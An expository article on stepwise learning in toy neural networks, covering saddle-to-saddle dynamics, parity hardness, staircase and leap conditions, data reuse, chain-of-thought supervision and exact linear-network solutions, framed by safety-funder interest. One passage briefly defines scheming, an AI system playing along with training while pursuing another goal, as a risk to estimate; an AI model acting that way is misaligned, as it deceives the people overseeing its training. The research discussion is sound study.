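# Toy models of stepwise learning as tests of theories of neural network training

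## What stepwise learning is and why toy models are used to study it

Stepwise learning is a pattern in which a neural network learns its solution one piece at a time during training, and its error falls as it learns each piece. Researchers study it mostly in toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data. Because the researchers designed the data, they know its structure in full. Several theories predict which pieces the network learns first and how long each one takes. People working on AI safety would like to use such theories on large language models, where nobody has a right answer to compare the predictions with. Toy models make it easier to find out whether a theory is wrong.

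### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. An input goes in (a picture, some text, a row of bits), the network multiplies, adds and transforms it layer by layer, and an output comes out. The loss is a single number for how wrong those outputs are on average over the training data. Training means changing the weights so that the loss goes down, and nearly everyone does this with some version of gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, for how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the opposite direction, then works out the slopes again, and so on for thousands or millions of rounds. With $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the move,

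$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

and the starting weights $\theta^{(0)}$ are usually small random numbers.

People usually picture training as walking downhill on a loss landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Training is local because each step uses only the slope at the current location. It moves toward an excellent solution elsewhere only if the slope happens to lead that way.

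The gradient of the loss can be zero at a point that isn't a minimum. About the smallest network with such a point has two weights $a$ and $b$ in a chain, so that its output is $abx$, and learns the target $sx$. If the inputs have an average squared size of 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are zero at $a=b=0$. For $s=1$, the loss there is 0.5, but it falls to about 0.49 at $a=b=0.1$ and rises to about 0.51 at $a=0.1$, $b=-0.1$. A point like this, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, is called a saddle point. A network that starts near one improves very slowly at first, because each weight grows slowly while the other is small. This stretch of training, in which the loss barely falls, is called a plateau. It ends abruptly because each weight grows faster as the other gets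 larger.

Two of these chains can be trained side by side, a strong one with $s=3$ and a weak one with $s=1$, with all four weights starting at 0.01. The loss stays just under 5 at first. At about $t=1.7$ (time here is the number of updates multiplied by $\eta$), the strong chain is halfway to its target and the loss is falling toward 0.5. The loss then stays flat until about $t=4.6$, when the weak chain learns and the loss drops to zero. The loss curve has two plateaus and two drops, although the update rule does not specify an order for learning the chains.

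More complex networks produce the same curve. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show this for six networks, including convolutional networks and a simplified form of attention, the central mechanism of the transformers used in today's language models. In each case, the network spends the middle plateau near a saddle point where a single unit (a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head) could do everything the whole network is doing. After the second drop, the network needs two units. Zhang and colleagues call the units that the current solution needs "effective", and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is the movement from one saddle to the next. Stepwise learning also occurs in networks that are not simplified. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes plateau-like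 curves as a common feature of neural network training, and *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports clear stages in GPT-2-style transformers learning an artificial grammar.

### What counts as stepwise

The curve is suggestive, but it would make a poor definition. Learning is stepwise, in the sense that matters here, when three things hold:

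1. The structure the network ends up with has several parts.
2. Each step changes only a little of what the network already does.
3. Each step lowers the loss.

The two chains easily meet the conditions. There are two parts, learning the weak chain does not change the strong one, and learning each chain brings enough benefit to offset any drawbacks.

A parity function fails the third condition. For example, the label might be the product of three bits out of thirty, with each bit written as $+1$ or $-1$. A network that has found two of the three predicts no better than one that has found none, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which standard networks learned such functions in one sharp transition, after roughly $n^{O(k)}$ updates for $k$ relevant bits out of $n$. The paper also recounts that the weights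 had been drifting towards the answer all along, although this did not show in the loss curve.

At the other extreme, the loss falls smoothly, and the network never acquires a separate piece of the solution at an identifiable moment. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a demonstration in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a fixed network of three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights have to grow a lot to compensate, and they turn to cluster along the directions of the three target neurons. When the output is instead multiplied by 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still falls. In this second regime, called lazy training, many tiny weight changes together produce the right output.

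So a loss curve can hide progress when it is flat, and it can hide steps when it is smooth. If there were a thousand chains of slightly different strengths instead of two, each would still be learned abruptly at its own time, but the total loss would appear to fall gradually. To tell whether learning was stepwise, we have to look at the individual parts, which requires knowing what they are.

### Why the order of learning might matter for safety

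Training data never determine what a network will do on every possible input. Suppose that two bits agree in every training example, and the label is their shared value. A network that reads only the left bit and one that reads only the right bit will both label every training example correctly, but they will give different answers when the bits differ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the general point that a held-out test from the same distribution as the training data cannot distinguish two such mechanisms. A training process's tendency to produce one of them rather than the other is its inductive bias.

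If learning is stepwise, this bias depends on the path training takes to a solution. A solution whose parts each reduce the loss on their own has an advantage over a more compact one that reduces it only when complete. This idea, known as the low-hanging fruit prior, conflicts with at least some versions of the common claim that networks prefer simple solutions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. For Zhang and colleagues, a simple solution is one that needs few effective units. For Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), it is one with a short description, and a network should abandon a simple shortcut for a more complex feature only once there is enough data for the better fit to outweigh the longer description. Two such measures can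 rank the same pair of solutions in opposite orders, so the claim that networks learn simple solutions first predicts little unless it specifies a measure.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants for technical AI safety grants, suggests using toy models to investigate this. (The funder has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.) The guide accompanied Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered roughly \$40 million across 21 research areas. One area was the theoretical study of inductive biases, and its example projects included a theory of inductive bias for a specific model of computation. The guide's two candidates were Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) and automata (machines that read symbols one at a time and switch between a limited number of internal states). Restricting the theory to such a model makes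 complexity countable. A step might add a certain number of gates or one more state, and a theory can then predict which step should be easier. The guide adds that it "may also be feasible" to develop toy models that learn complex structures in incremental local steps, and to test the theory's predictions on them.

That is one suggestion in a long document, and Open Philanthropy did not star the area as one of its favourites, but the reasons behind the suggestion are more important. Open Philanthropy wanted to know why networks generalize as well as they do, especially to inputs unlike their training data, and when they fail to generalize. It wanted a better estimate of how likely scheming is, where an AI system plays along with its training while pursuing some other goal. It also wanted to know what kinds of internal structure training tends to produce, so that interpretability researchers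 would know what to look for.

According to the guide, a thorough experiment is usually better than mathematics for answering questions about today's language models. Theory is more useful for questions that no experiment can fully answer, such as whether any input at all would trigger a given behaviour. As systems become more capable, the search for such inputs grows, and people have more reason to distrust the systems' outputs during tests. This is a good reason to want a theory, but not to trust any particular one, so applicants for funding had to avoid relying on assumptions that fail in realistic settings and verify that real networks don't commonly violate their claims. Open Philanthropy also preferred regular experimental checks, first in toy models and then in real language models as early as possible. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also wants work on models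 of training dynamics, meaning how weights and behaviour change over a training run, and lists it in *Learning Theory*, part of its Alignment Project's research agenda.

### What a toy model offers

Language model training is hard to predict because it is complex, even though, as Simon and colleagues point out, the update rule is explicit and whoever runs the training can record every weight and gradient. Much of that complexity is in the data, which people can read example by example but cannot characterize simply. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes how language models acquire skills as still mostly unpredictable. To test a theory of learning order on such a model, a researcher first has to discover what the parts are and then find out when each one formed, so any disagreement with the theory could come from a mistake in either step.

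The experimenter builds the parts of a toy model, so they are known in advance. For the two chains, one can plot $ab$ and $cd$ separately and see when the model learned each.

Knowing how skills depend on each other matters at least as much. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino effect" in networks learning several parity tasks, where some skills start to improve just as others finish. It gives two possible causes: one task may weigh more in training than another, or one may be built out of the other. Skill A precedes skill B in both cases, so the order alone doesn't reveal the cause. With synthetic data, the experimenter can give the tasks equal weight, or remove A, and train again. If the network still learns B at the same point without A, B didn't depend on A. Nobody can cleanly remove grammar, for example, from internet text to test whether learning arithmetic depends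 on it.

Toy models also take little compute to retrain. Each training run has a random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A large language model is trained once, or perhaps a few times, but a toy model can be trained hundreds of times with different seeds. That is enough to tell whether a model learns things in a certain order because of the data or because of the starting weights it happened to get. Transformers small enough to train repeatedly can still show recognizable stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Open Philanthropy cites as its template, reports stages that were similar from seed to seed.

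The drawback of a toy model is that it may apply to very little. Simon and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about toy models, concede that each current nonlinear one captures only part of the dynamics and that no common framework connects them. Different mechanisms can produce the same two plateaus and two drops, so fitting the curve is only weak evidence for a theory. Distinguishing the mechanisms requires more specific questions.

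### Four questions

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a step usually means that the network gains one more effective unit. It could also mean that the network learns one more term of a Boolean function, one more level of a grammar, or a whole circuit (a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation). These steps need not coincide, since a single circuit can require several units.

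In the two chains, the order of learning depends on strength, which comes from the data. In linear attention, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues find that which unit grows first depends partly on which happened to start with the largest weights. Dependency may also affect the order, as the Domino effect shows.

Starting the two chains at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 delays the second drop from about $t=4.6$ to about $t=9.2$, so making the initial weights a hundred times smaller only doubles the wait. For a parity function, the wait grows far more steeply with the number of bits the network has to find at once.

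If the chains start at 0.5 instead of at small weights, the plateaus nearly disappear, and the two parts are learned at about $t=0.4$ and $t=0.55$. If the weights start small but both chains have the same strength, the two drops merge into one. Zhang and colleagues saw this merging in linear networks. In linear attention, equal strengths shortened the plateaus but didn't remove them, because the units still had different random starts. To test whether the data alone are spacing out the steps, an experimenter can therefore equalize the strengths and see whether the steps remain.

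## Boolean functions that can be learned only through intermediate steps

Some functions are easy to compute but very slow to learn by gradient descent, unless something in the data also rewards part of the answer. The standard example is the parity function, here for a secret subset $S$ of $n$ input bits, each again written as $+1$ or $-1$:

$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

The learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to predict the label of a new input, which in practice means finding $S$.

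### Easy for algebra, hard for gradient descent

A student can find $S$ with pencil and paper by solving linear equations. If the bits and labels are written as 0 and 1 instead, the label is 1 when the secret bits add up to an odd number and 0 when they add up to an even number. Each example then gives a linear equation in an arithmetic where $1+1=0$, and the unknown $s_i$ is 1 if bit $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the three-bit inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. The first equation is $s_1+s_2=1$ and the third is $s_1+s_2+s_3=0$, so $s_3=1$. The second equation, $s_2+s_3=1$, then gives $s_2=0$, and the first gives $s_1=1$, so $S$ consists of the first and third bits.

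With $n$ bits, about $2n$ random examples are enough, since the chance that more than one candidate fits them all is below $2^{-n}$. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, then takes roughly $n^3$ operations.

A small network can also compute the function by combining the secret bits two at a time, with a few neurons for each combination. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), even one neuron is enough if its output is a sine wave of its weighted input. The output can then switch between $+1$ and $-1$ each time one more secret bit is on.

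So the difficulty lies in finding the secret bits. On random inputs, the parities of two different subsets are uncorrelated. Multiplying $\chi_S$ by $\chi_T$ cancels the bits they share and leaves the product of the bits in only one subset, which is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time. This is why, as in the earlier three-bit example, the parity of all but one of the secret bits predicts the answer no better than chance.

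The gradient is almost as uninformative. Under squared error, the secret subset affects the gradient for weight $\theta_j$ only through the average of $\chi_S(x)\,g_j(x)$, where $g_j(x)$ is how much the network's output on $x$ changes when that weight goes up a little. There are $2^n$ possible subsets. Their parities are uncorrelated, and every function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of them, so

$$\sum_{S}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,g_j(x)\big]\Big)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[g_j(x)^2\big].$$

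This is Pythagoras' theorem in $2^n$ dimensions. The right-hand side is a fixed total for all the subsets, so a randomly chosen subset accounts for a fraction $2^{-n}$ of it on average. With $n=100$, that fraction is about $10^{-30}$, and the signal, which is the square root, is about $10^{-15}$ of the typical size of $g_j$. Averaging over $m$ examples leaves a random error of about $1/\sqrt m$, so it would take around $10^{30}$ examples to determine the signal's sign. A deeper network has different functions $g_j$, but the same constraint applies. At every step, the update is practically the same whichever subset is the secret one.

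This result applies only to a random subset $S$ whose size grows with $n$. According to *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021), noisy gradient descent on networks of polynomial size learns products of $k\le n/2$ bits efficiently only if $k$ stays constant as $n$ grows. A programmer who already knows $S$ can write it into the starting weights.

The result also assumes that training uses the data only through averages of limited precision. This makes training a statistical query algorithm, which *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (2017) describes as a learner that can estimate the average of any function of a single labelled example. Gaussian elimination falls outside this class because it has to combine several examples. Training on very small batches with very precise gradients also falls outside it. Abbe and colleagues note that purpose-built networks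 trained this way can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, a result based partly on *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021). But such networks have separate parts wired for separate jobs, so we can learn little from them about ordinary networks.

Gaussian elimination fails when a few labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict each other. Researchers believe that with such errors every algorithm needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, meaning at least $n$ to a power proportional to $k$.

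### Slow progress under a flat loss

Networks do learn the hidden subset when it is small. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, using batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and several losses and initialization schemes. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 updates at some learning rate. Small transformers also succeeded, though only with batches of 16 or more. Almost all configurations showed the sharp transition mentioned earlier.

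Barak and colleagues found evidence that training does not find the subset by random search. A random search has the same chance of success at every step, so its most common finishing time is the first step, but they saw no such early finishes in a million runs. The finishing time also depended heavily on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network happened to see. Making the network wider stopped helping beyond a certain width, whereas extra neurons would keep speeding up a random search by trying more candidates in parallel.

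Their explanation is that the gradient carries a small but useful signal from the start. A neuron that puts some weight on every bit and then applies a nonlinear function outputs a little of every possible product, including the product of the secret bits. In an example with five bits, the first two of them secret, a neuron outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. All five weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the label times the output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the gradient is $-0.1875$ for each of the two secret bits and $+0.0625$ for each of the other three. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the weights on the secret bits and lowers the rest, so the gradient identifies the subset even though a single neuron of this kind can't compute the parity.

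Barak and colleagues call this difference the Fourier gap. For a neuron that starts with equal weights, the gap shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes around $n^{k-1}$ examples. This fits with the hardness argument, since the gap is large enough to use when $k = 3$ but far too small when $k = 50$.

A simplified network shows why the loss stays flat in the meantime. It divides the input into $k$ blocks with one secret bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the sums together. Under the same loss, the average gradient pushes up the weight on each secret bit at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other $k-1$ secret bits, and leaves all other weights alone. If the secret weights all start at the same value $m$, then

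$$\frac{dm}{dt}=m^{\,k-1}.$$

For $k=2$, this is how the two-weight chain started to grow. Learning starts much more slowly and finishes more abruptly when $k$ is larger. Barak and colleagues proved that with $k\ge3$ and many inputs, this network's error is at least 49% for nearly all of its training time.

Barak and colleagues tracked the hidden drift of the weights in ordinary networks by plotting the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew gradually throughout the plateau, but looked different when the network was only fitting noise. Despite this gradual progress, the learning isn't stepwise, because in the simplified network all the secret weights grow together, and none of them lowers the error much until the others have grown too.

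### Staircases

A product of ten bits out of thirty is much harder than a product of three, since there are about 30 million possible subsets instead of about 4,000. Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network on such a product in their 2021 experiments, and it made no real progress. They then trained the same network, with the same settings, on the sum

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_{10},$$

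and its error fell almost to zero. The sum contains the product that the network couldn't learn, plus nine shorter ones. The researchers tracked how strongly the network's output correlated with each product, and the correlations rose in order of length. The first bit correlates with the label on its own, so the network finds it easily. After that, finding $x_1x_2$ takes only one more bit, and so on up the staircase.

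A function has the staircase property if every product in it with two or more variables contains another of its products with exactly one variable fewer, and if the products' nonzero coefficients are comparable in size. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn such functions in polynomial time, but their proof uses an unusual procedure that trains one neuron at a time in a network with sparse random connections.

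Gradient descent depends on the lower steps more than some other learning algorithms do. Suppose the staircase goes up to the product of all $n$ bits but its lower steps are missing. A statistical query algorithm can start from that product, because there is only one, and work its way down by removing one variable at a time. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks can't learn this function efficiently by gradient descent if many steps are missing and many remain.

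A year later, *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gave a more general condition that covers ordinary two-layer networks. Each product can build on all the variables in earlier products, even if these came from different products, but it can add at most one new variable. The function $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$, where the $z_i$ are the few variables that matter, hidden among $d$ inputs, meets this condition because the first four terms contain every variable in the last one. The function $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ doesn't, because $z_3$ and $z_4$ first appear in the same product.

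The 2022 paper proves that this property is necessary for a wide two-layer network to learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$. It is also nearly sufficient. The network fails to learn some functions with symmetric coefficients that have the property, but a random choice of coefficients has zero probability of producing one. Methods that only adjust weights on fixed features need on the order of $d^D$ examples, where $D$ is the number of variables in the longest product, whether or not the shorter products are present. These methods include networks in the lazy regime, so whether a staircase helps depends on how the experimenter initializes the network as well as on the data.

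### Counting the leap

The merged-staircase property only gives a yes or a no. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, replaced it with a number, the leap. Write the target function as a sum of products, and let $S_1,\dots,S_m$ be the sets of variables in them. Put the products in some order and count how many new variables each one brings in. The largest of these counts is the cost of that order, and the leap is the cost of the cheapest order:

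$$\mathrm{Leap}(h)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_{i}\;\Big|\,S_{\pi(i)}\setminus\bigcup_{j<i}S_{\pi(j)}\Big|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders of the $m$ products.

| Function | New variables per product, in a cheapest order | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| $z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 2, 2 | 2 |
| $z_1z_2z_3+z_3z_4$ | 2, 2 (starting with $z_3z_4$) | 2 |
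| $z_1+z_1z_2z_3+z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6z_7$ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | 4 |
| $z_1+z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6z_7$ | 1, 6 | 6 |

In the fourth row, starting with $z_1z_2z_3$ would require a leap of 3, which is why the definition takes the minimum over orders. The functions in the fifth and last rows differ only by the term $z_1z_2z_3$, which reduces the leap from 6 to 4 by revealing two of the six variables early.

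The definition also covers inputs with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The pieces are then Hermite polynomials, such as $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$, which replace the products of bits used above. A new variable counts as many times as its degree, so $z_1^3-3z_1$ has a leap of 3 even though it involves only one variable.

### How long a leap takes

Abbe and colleagues conjecture in the 2023 paper that a fully connected network needs about

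$$d^{\max(k-1,\,1)}$$

updates to learn a function of leap $k$, ignoring logarithms. The conjecture assumes squared error, a fresh random example for every update, starting weights with no preferred direction, and a number of relevant variables that stays fixed as $d$ grows. It again leaves out a negligible set of coefficients.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. The starting weights are about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. By the growth equation above, the weights on $k$ hidden variables take a time of about $d^{(k-2)/2}$ to become large, where time is the number of updates $T$ multiplied by their size $\eta$. Each update uses one example, so it also adds noise. The noise accumulates like a random walk, to about $\eta\sqrt T$, and must stay below $1/\sqrt d$ or it will exceed the starting weights. That limits $\eta$ to about $d^{-k/2}$, so $T$ is about $d^{(k-2)/2}\cdot d^{k/2}=d^{k-1}$.

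With $d=100$ inputs and only $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ as the target, the leap is 4, and the conjecture predicts about $100^3$, or a million, updates. Adding $z_1z_2$ to the target reduces the leap to 2 and the prediction to about a hundred updates. The weights all start at about 0.1, so the gradient for the weight on $z_3$ is initially about $0.1^3=0.001$ in size. Once the network has learned $z_1z_2$, its weights on those two variables are of order 1, and the gradient for the weight on $z_3$ rises to about 0.1. Logarithms and constants could change both predictions a lot, so I would trust the ten-thousand-fold gap more than either number.

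The target with two terms is more complicated by most ordinary measures, since it contains the other target's only term plus a second, but it should be much faster to learn. Comparing the two is therefore a good test of the low-hanging fruit prior against accounts in which networks are biased toward functions with shorter descriptions.

Only part of the conjecture has been proved. Abbe and colleagues proved the $d^{k-1}$ count for two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, when each term of the target contains the previous one and adds a leap of at least 2. Their proof assumes that the first layer is trained to completion before the second and that the weights are kept within bounds, neither of which is normal practice. Proving the length of each separate plateau also requires a step size that changes during training and leaps that grow from one term to the next. It is not known whether the same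 pattern holds when a large leap comes before a small one.

For bits, the evidence consists of the 2022 theorem for leap 1, some experiments, and a lower bound. The lower bound applies to learners that can only query the correlation between the label and a function of the input. They need on the order of $d^k$ queries, which matches the conjectured total running time, because each of the $d^{k-1}$ updates adjusts $d$ weights per neuron. But these learners receive noisy averages, while the networks in the conjecture are trained on one example at a time, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them. The figure of a million updates in the example is therefore a well-supported conjecture.

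The most striking of the experiments used the target

$$z_1+z_1z_2\cdots z_5+z_1z_2\cdots z_9+z_1z_2\cdots z_{14}$$

with 100 input bits and 300 neurons. Abbe and colleagues trained both layers together with a constant step size, as people do in practice. The terms contain 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network picked up the first term in roughly $d$ steps, the second and third in roughly $d^3$ each, and the last in roughly $d^4$. At $d=100$, that is about a hundred steps, then a million, another million, and a hundred million, with a plateau before each later drop in the error. The nine-variable term took about as long as the five-variable one because both added four new variables. The theory doesn't explain why a constant step size works this well.

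The researchers also trained five-layer networks on $z_1+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2\cdots z_6$ with 50, 100, 200 and 400 input bits, and the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of bits grew. Small starting weights also produce this sort of movement from saddle to saddle, but here the length of each plateau depends on how many variables the network has yet to learn.

The leap measures how long a network takes to find the relevant variables, but fitting the function afterwards can also take a long time. On Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network quickly found the variables in $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$, which has leap 1, but then had trouble fitting the three terms. A five-layer network did better. Abbe and colleagues also describe a target that reveals every relevant variable through a simple linear term and adds a parity of many of those variables. Its leap is 1, but the parity may still be hard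 to fit. Leap is therefore most reliable when there are few relevant variables. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) generalizes staircases for deep networks, in which later layers can build on products computed by earlier layers.

### Reusing data and changing the loss

With squared error and fresh examples, the label $y$ affects the gradient only through its correlation with functions of the input. A training method that can also respond to $y^2$, or to some other function of $y$, may face a smaller leap. Consider this function of four bits:

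$$y=z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_4+z_1z_3z_4+z_2z_3z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

Its leap is 3, but it drops to 1 for a method that can use $y^2$. Squaring $y$ multiplies each three-bit product by the four-bit product, which leaves a single bit, so $y^2$ contains $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ and $z_4$ as separate terms. Squaring doesn't help with a parity, because its label is always $+1$ or $-1$, so $y^2$ is always 1.

One way to learn such functions is to use each example twice. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method that takes a gradient step on an example and then computes a second gradient on the same example. The first step makes the weights depend on the label. When the second gradient is computed, these weights and the input go through the neuron's nonlinear activation together, so the update depends on the label in a nonlinear way. For Gaussian inputs and any polynomial target,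 the paper proves that the network starts to align with relevant directions within about $d(\log d)^2$ examples. For the polynomial $z^3-3z$, training takes about $d^2$ steps with fresh examples and about $d$ with repeated ones. For the corresponding fourth-degree polynomial, repetition reduces the count from $d^3$ to nearly $d$.

This seriously limits the leap as a prediction, since people often train on the same data several times. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the effect to survive when other examples come between the two uses of the same example, although their proof covers only immediate repetition. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) had already shown that two passes over one batch can beat the leap limit, except for some symmetric functions. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) likewise finds that full-batch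 training needs fewer examples than one-pass training for targets that depend on a single direction.

Some functions still require intermediate steps when training data is reused. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that the sign of $z_1z_2z_3$, a parity built from Gaussian inputs, stayed hard to learn with repeated data. When they added the easy term $z_1^2-1$ to the target, the network in their simulations learned the first direction and then the other two. With reuse, a fourth-degree polynomial in $z_1$ can also serve as the first step, though it is too hard to help a network that sees each example only once. Reuse therefore changes which terms are easy, so experiments that test the original leap prediction should use fresh data for every update.

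Changing the loss can have a similar effect. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, define a separate leap for each loss function. Under squared error, it equals the leap above. Under absolute error, $|f(x)-y|$, the gradient depends on whether the output is above or below the label, which is enough to recover the power of general statistical queries. For some targets with $P$ relevant variables, switching to absolute error reduces the leap from $P-1$ to 1. They also showed that when the leap for their loss is 1, wide two-layer networks trained on random bits can learn from a number of fresh examples proportional to $d$. When the leap is larger, the networks get stuck on that timescale. For labels that are always $+1$ or $-1$, such as parities, no choice of loss gives this advantage.

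Changing the update rule also does not remove the known limit on how efficiently sparse parities can be learned. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that stochastic gradient descent can reach this limit if it uses only the sign of each gradient.

### Supervising the intermediate results

A teacher can supply the intermediate steps. To find the parity of eight hidden bits, for instance, a model could first compute the parities of four pairs, then combine these into two parities of four bits, and then combine those into the answer. Each result is the parity of two earlier values. If the model is also trained on the intermediate results, it never has to identify more than two relevant values at once.

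Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity if it writes out the intermediate parities before its answer, as language models do in a chain of thought. With teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct earlier results during training, a single gradient update is enough. Without intermediate supervision, every finite-precision gradient-based algorithm needs many updates.

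Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, asked whether such a model learns the chain all at once or one step at a time. They studied a similar one-layer transformer in which each step can read only the results of the step before. Supervised training without teacher forcing makes the model work from its own earlier results and compares each result with a fixed correct answer. Until the model gets the first step right, it can't learn from the correct answer for the second, because its inputs to the second step are wrong. The model therefore learns the steps in order, one per update, so eight hidden bits take three updates.

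Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, can teach all the steps in one update when the reward for each step depends on whether the model combined its previous results correctly, even if those results were wrong. Each step then gets useful feedback from the beginning. Rewarding only the final answer brings back the original problem. Lyu and colleagues show that the variation in the gradient across all possible parities of $d$ bits is then at most a constant divided by $2^d$.

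Lyu and colleagues use gradients averaged over all inputs and a large learning rate, so "one update" isn't a realistic training time. The order of learning is the more useful result, and it isn't due to reinforcement learning itself, because reinforcement learning could also become stepwise when they computed the rewards from the original input instead of from the model's previous results.

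## How small initial weights make a network learn one component at a time

Training stalls on a parity because finding some of its bits doesn't help until the network has found the rest. Small initial weights are enough to make training stall even when every part of the target correlates with the input from the first update. The simplest network that stalls this way is linear, and one short formula describes its entire training.

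### A network with an exact solution

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ and the result by a second matrix $W_2$, so its output is $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but it would train differently, because in the two-layer network the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how this affects training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

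With squared error, the gradient depends on the data only through correlations. If the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance, the only correlations that matter are those between inputs and outputs. Put these in a matrix $\Sigma$ with one row per output and one column per input. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple components:

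$$\Sigma=\sum_{\alpha}s_\alpha\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}.$$

Here $v_\alpha$ is a pattern across the inputs, $u_\alpha$ is the corresponding pattern across the outputs, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the link between them. The patterns of different components are orthogonal.

For one component of strength $s$, let $a$ be the network's weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and $b$ the weight from there to the output pattern. If the components start out in separate directions of the hidden layer, they never interfere with each other, and each one follows

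$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

These are the equations of a two-weight chain with target $s$, so a linear network is a bundle of such chains, one per component.

While both weights are tiny, $ab$ is negligible next to $s$, and the equations reduce to $da/dt=sb$ and $db/dt=sa$. Adding them shows that $a+b$ grows like $e^{st}$, and subtracting them shows that $a-b$ shrinks like $e^{-st}$. The two weights therefore soon become equal and grow exponentially, at a rate set by the strength of their own component. Once they are equal, their product $p=ab$ follows $dp/dt=2p(s-p)$. Growth is slow when $p$ is small and slow again when $p$ is close to $s$, which gives an S-shaped curve:

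$$p(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/p_0},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\Big(\frac{s}{p_0}-1\Big),$$

where $p_0$ is the starting product and $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the component is half learned.

If each weight in the earlier pair of chains, with strengths of 3 and 1, starts at 0.001, the starting product is one millionth. For the strong component, the logarithm is about 14.9, and dividing by 6 gives a half-way time of about 2.5. For the weak component, the logarithm is about 13.8, and dividing by 2 gives a half-way time of about 6.9. At $t=2.5$ the weak component has grown more than a hundredfold, but only to about 0.00014, far too little to affect the loss.

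A component takes about $2.2/s$ to go from 10% to 90% learned, which is 0.7 for the strong component and 2.2 for the weak one. This time doesn't depend on the starting product. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the wait before each drop without slowing the drop itself, so the steps look sharper.

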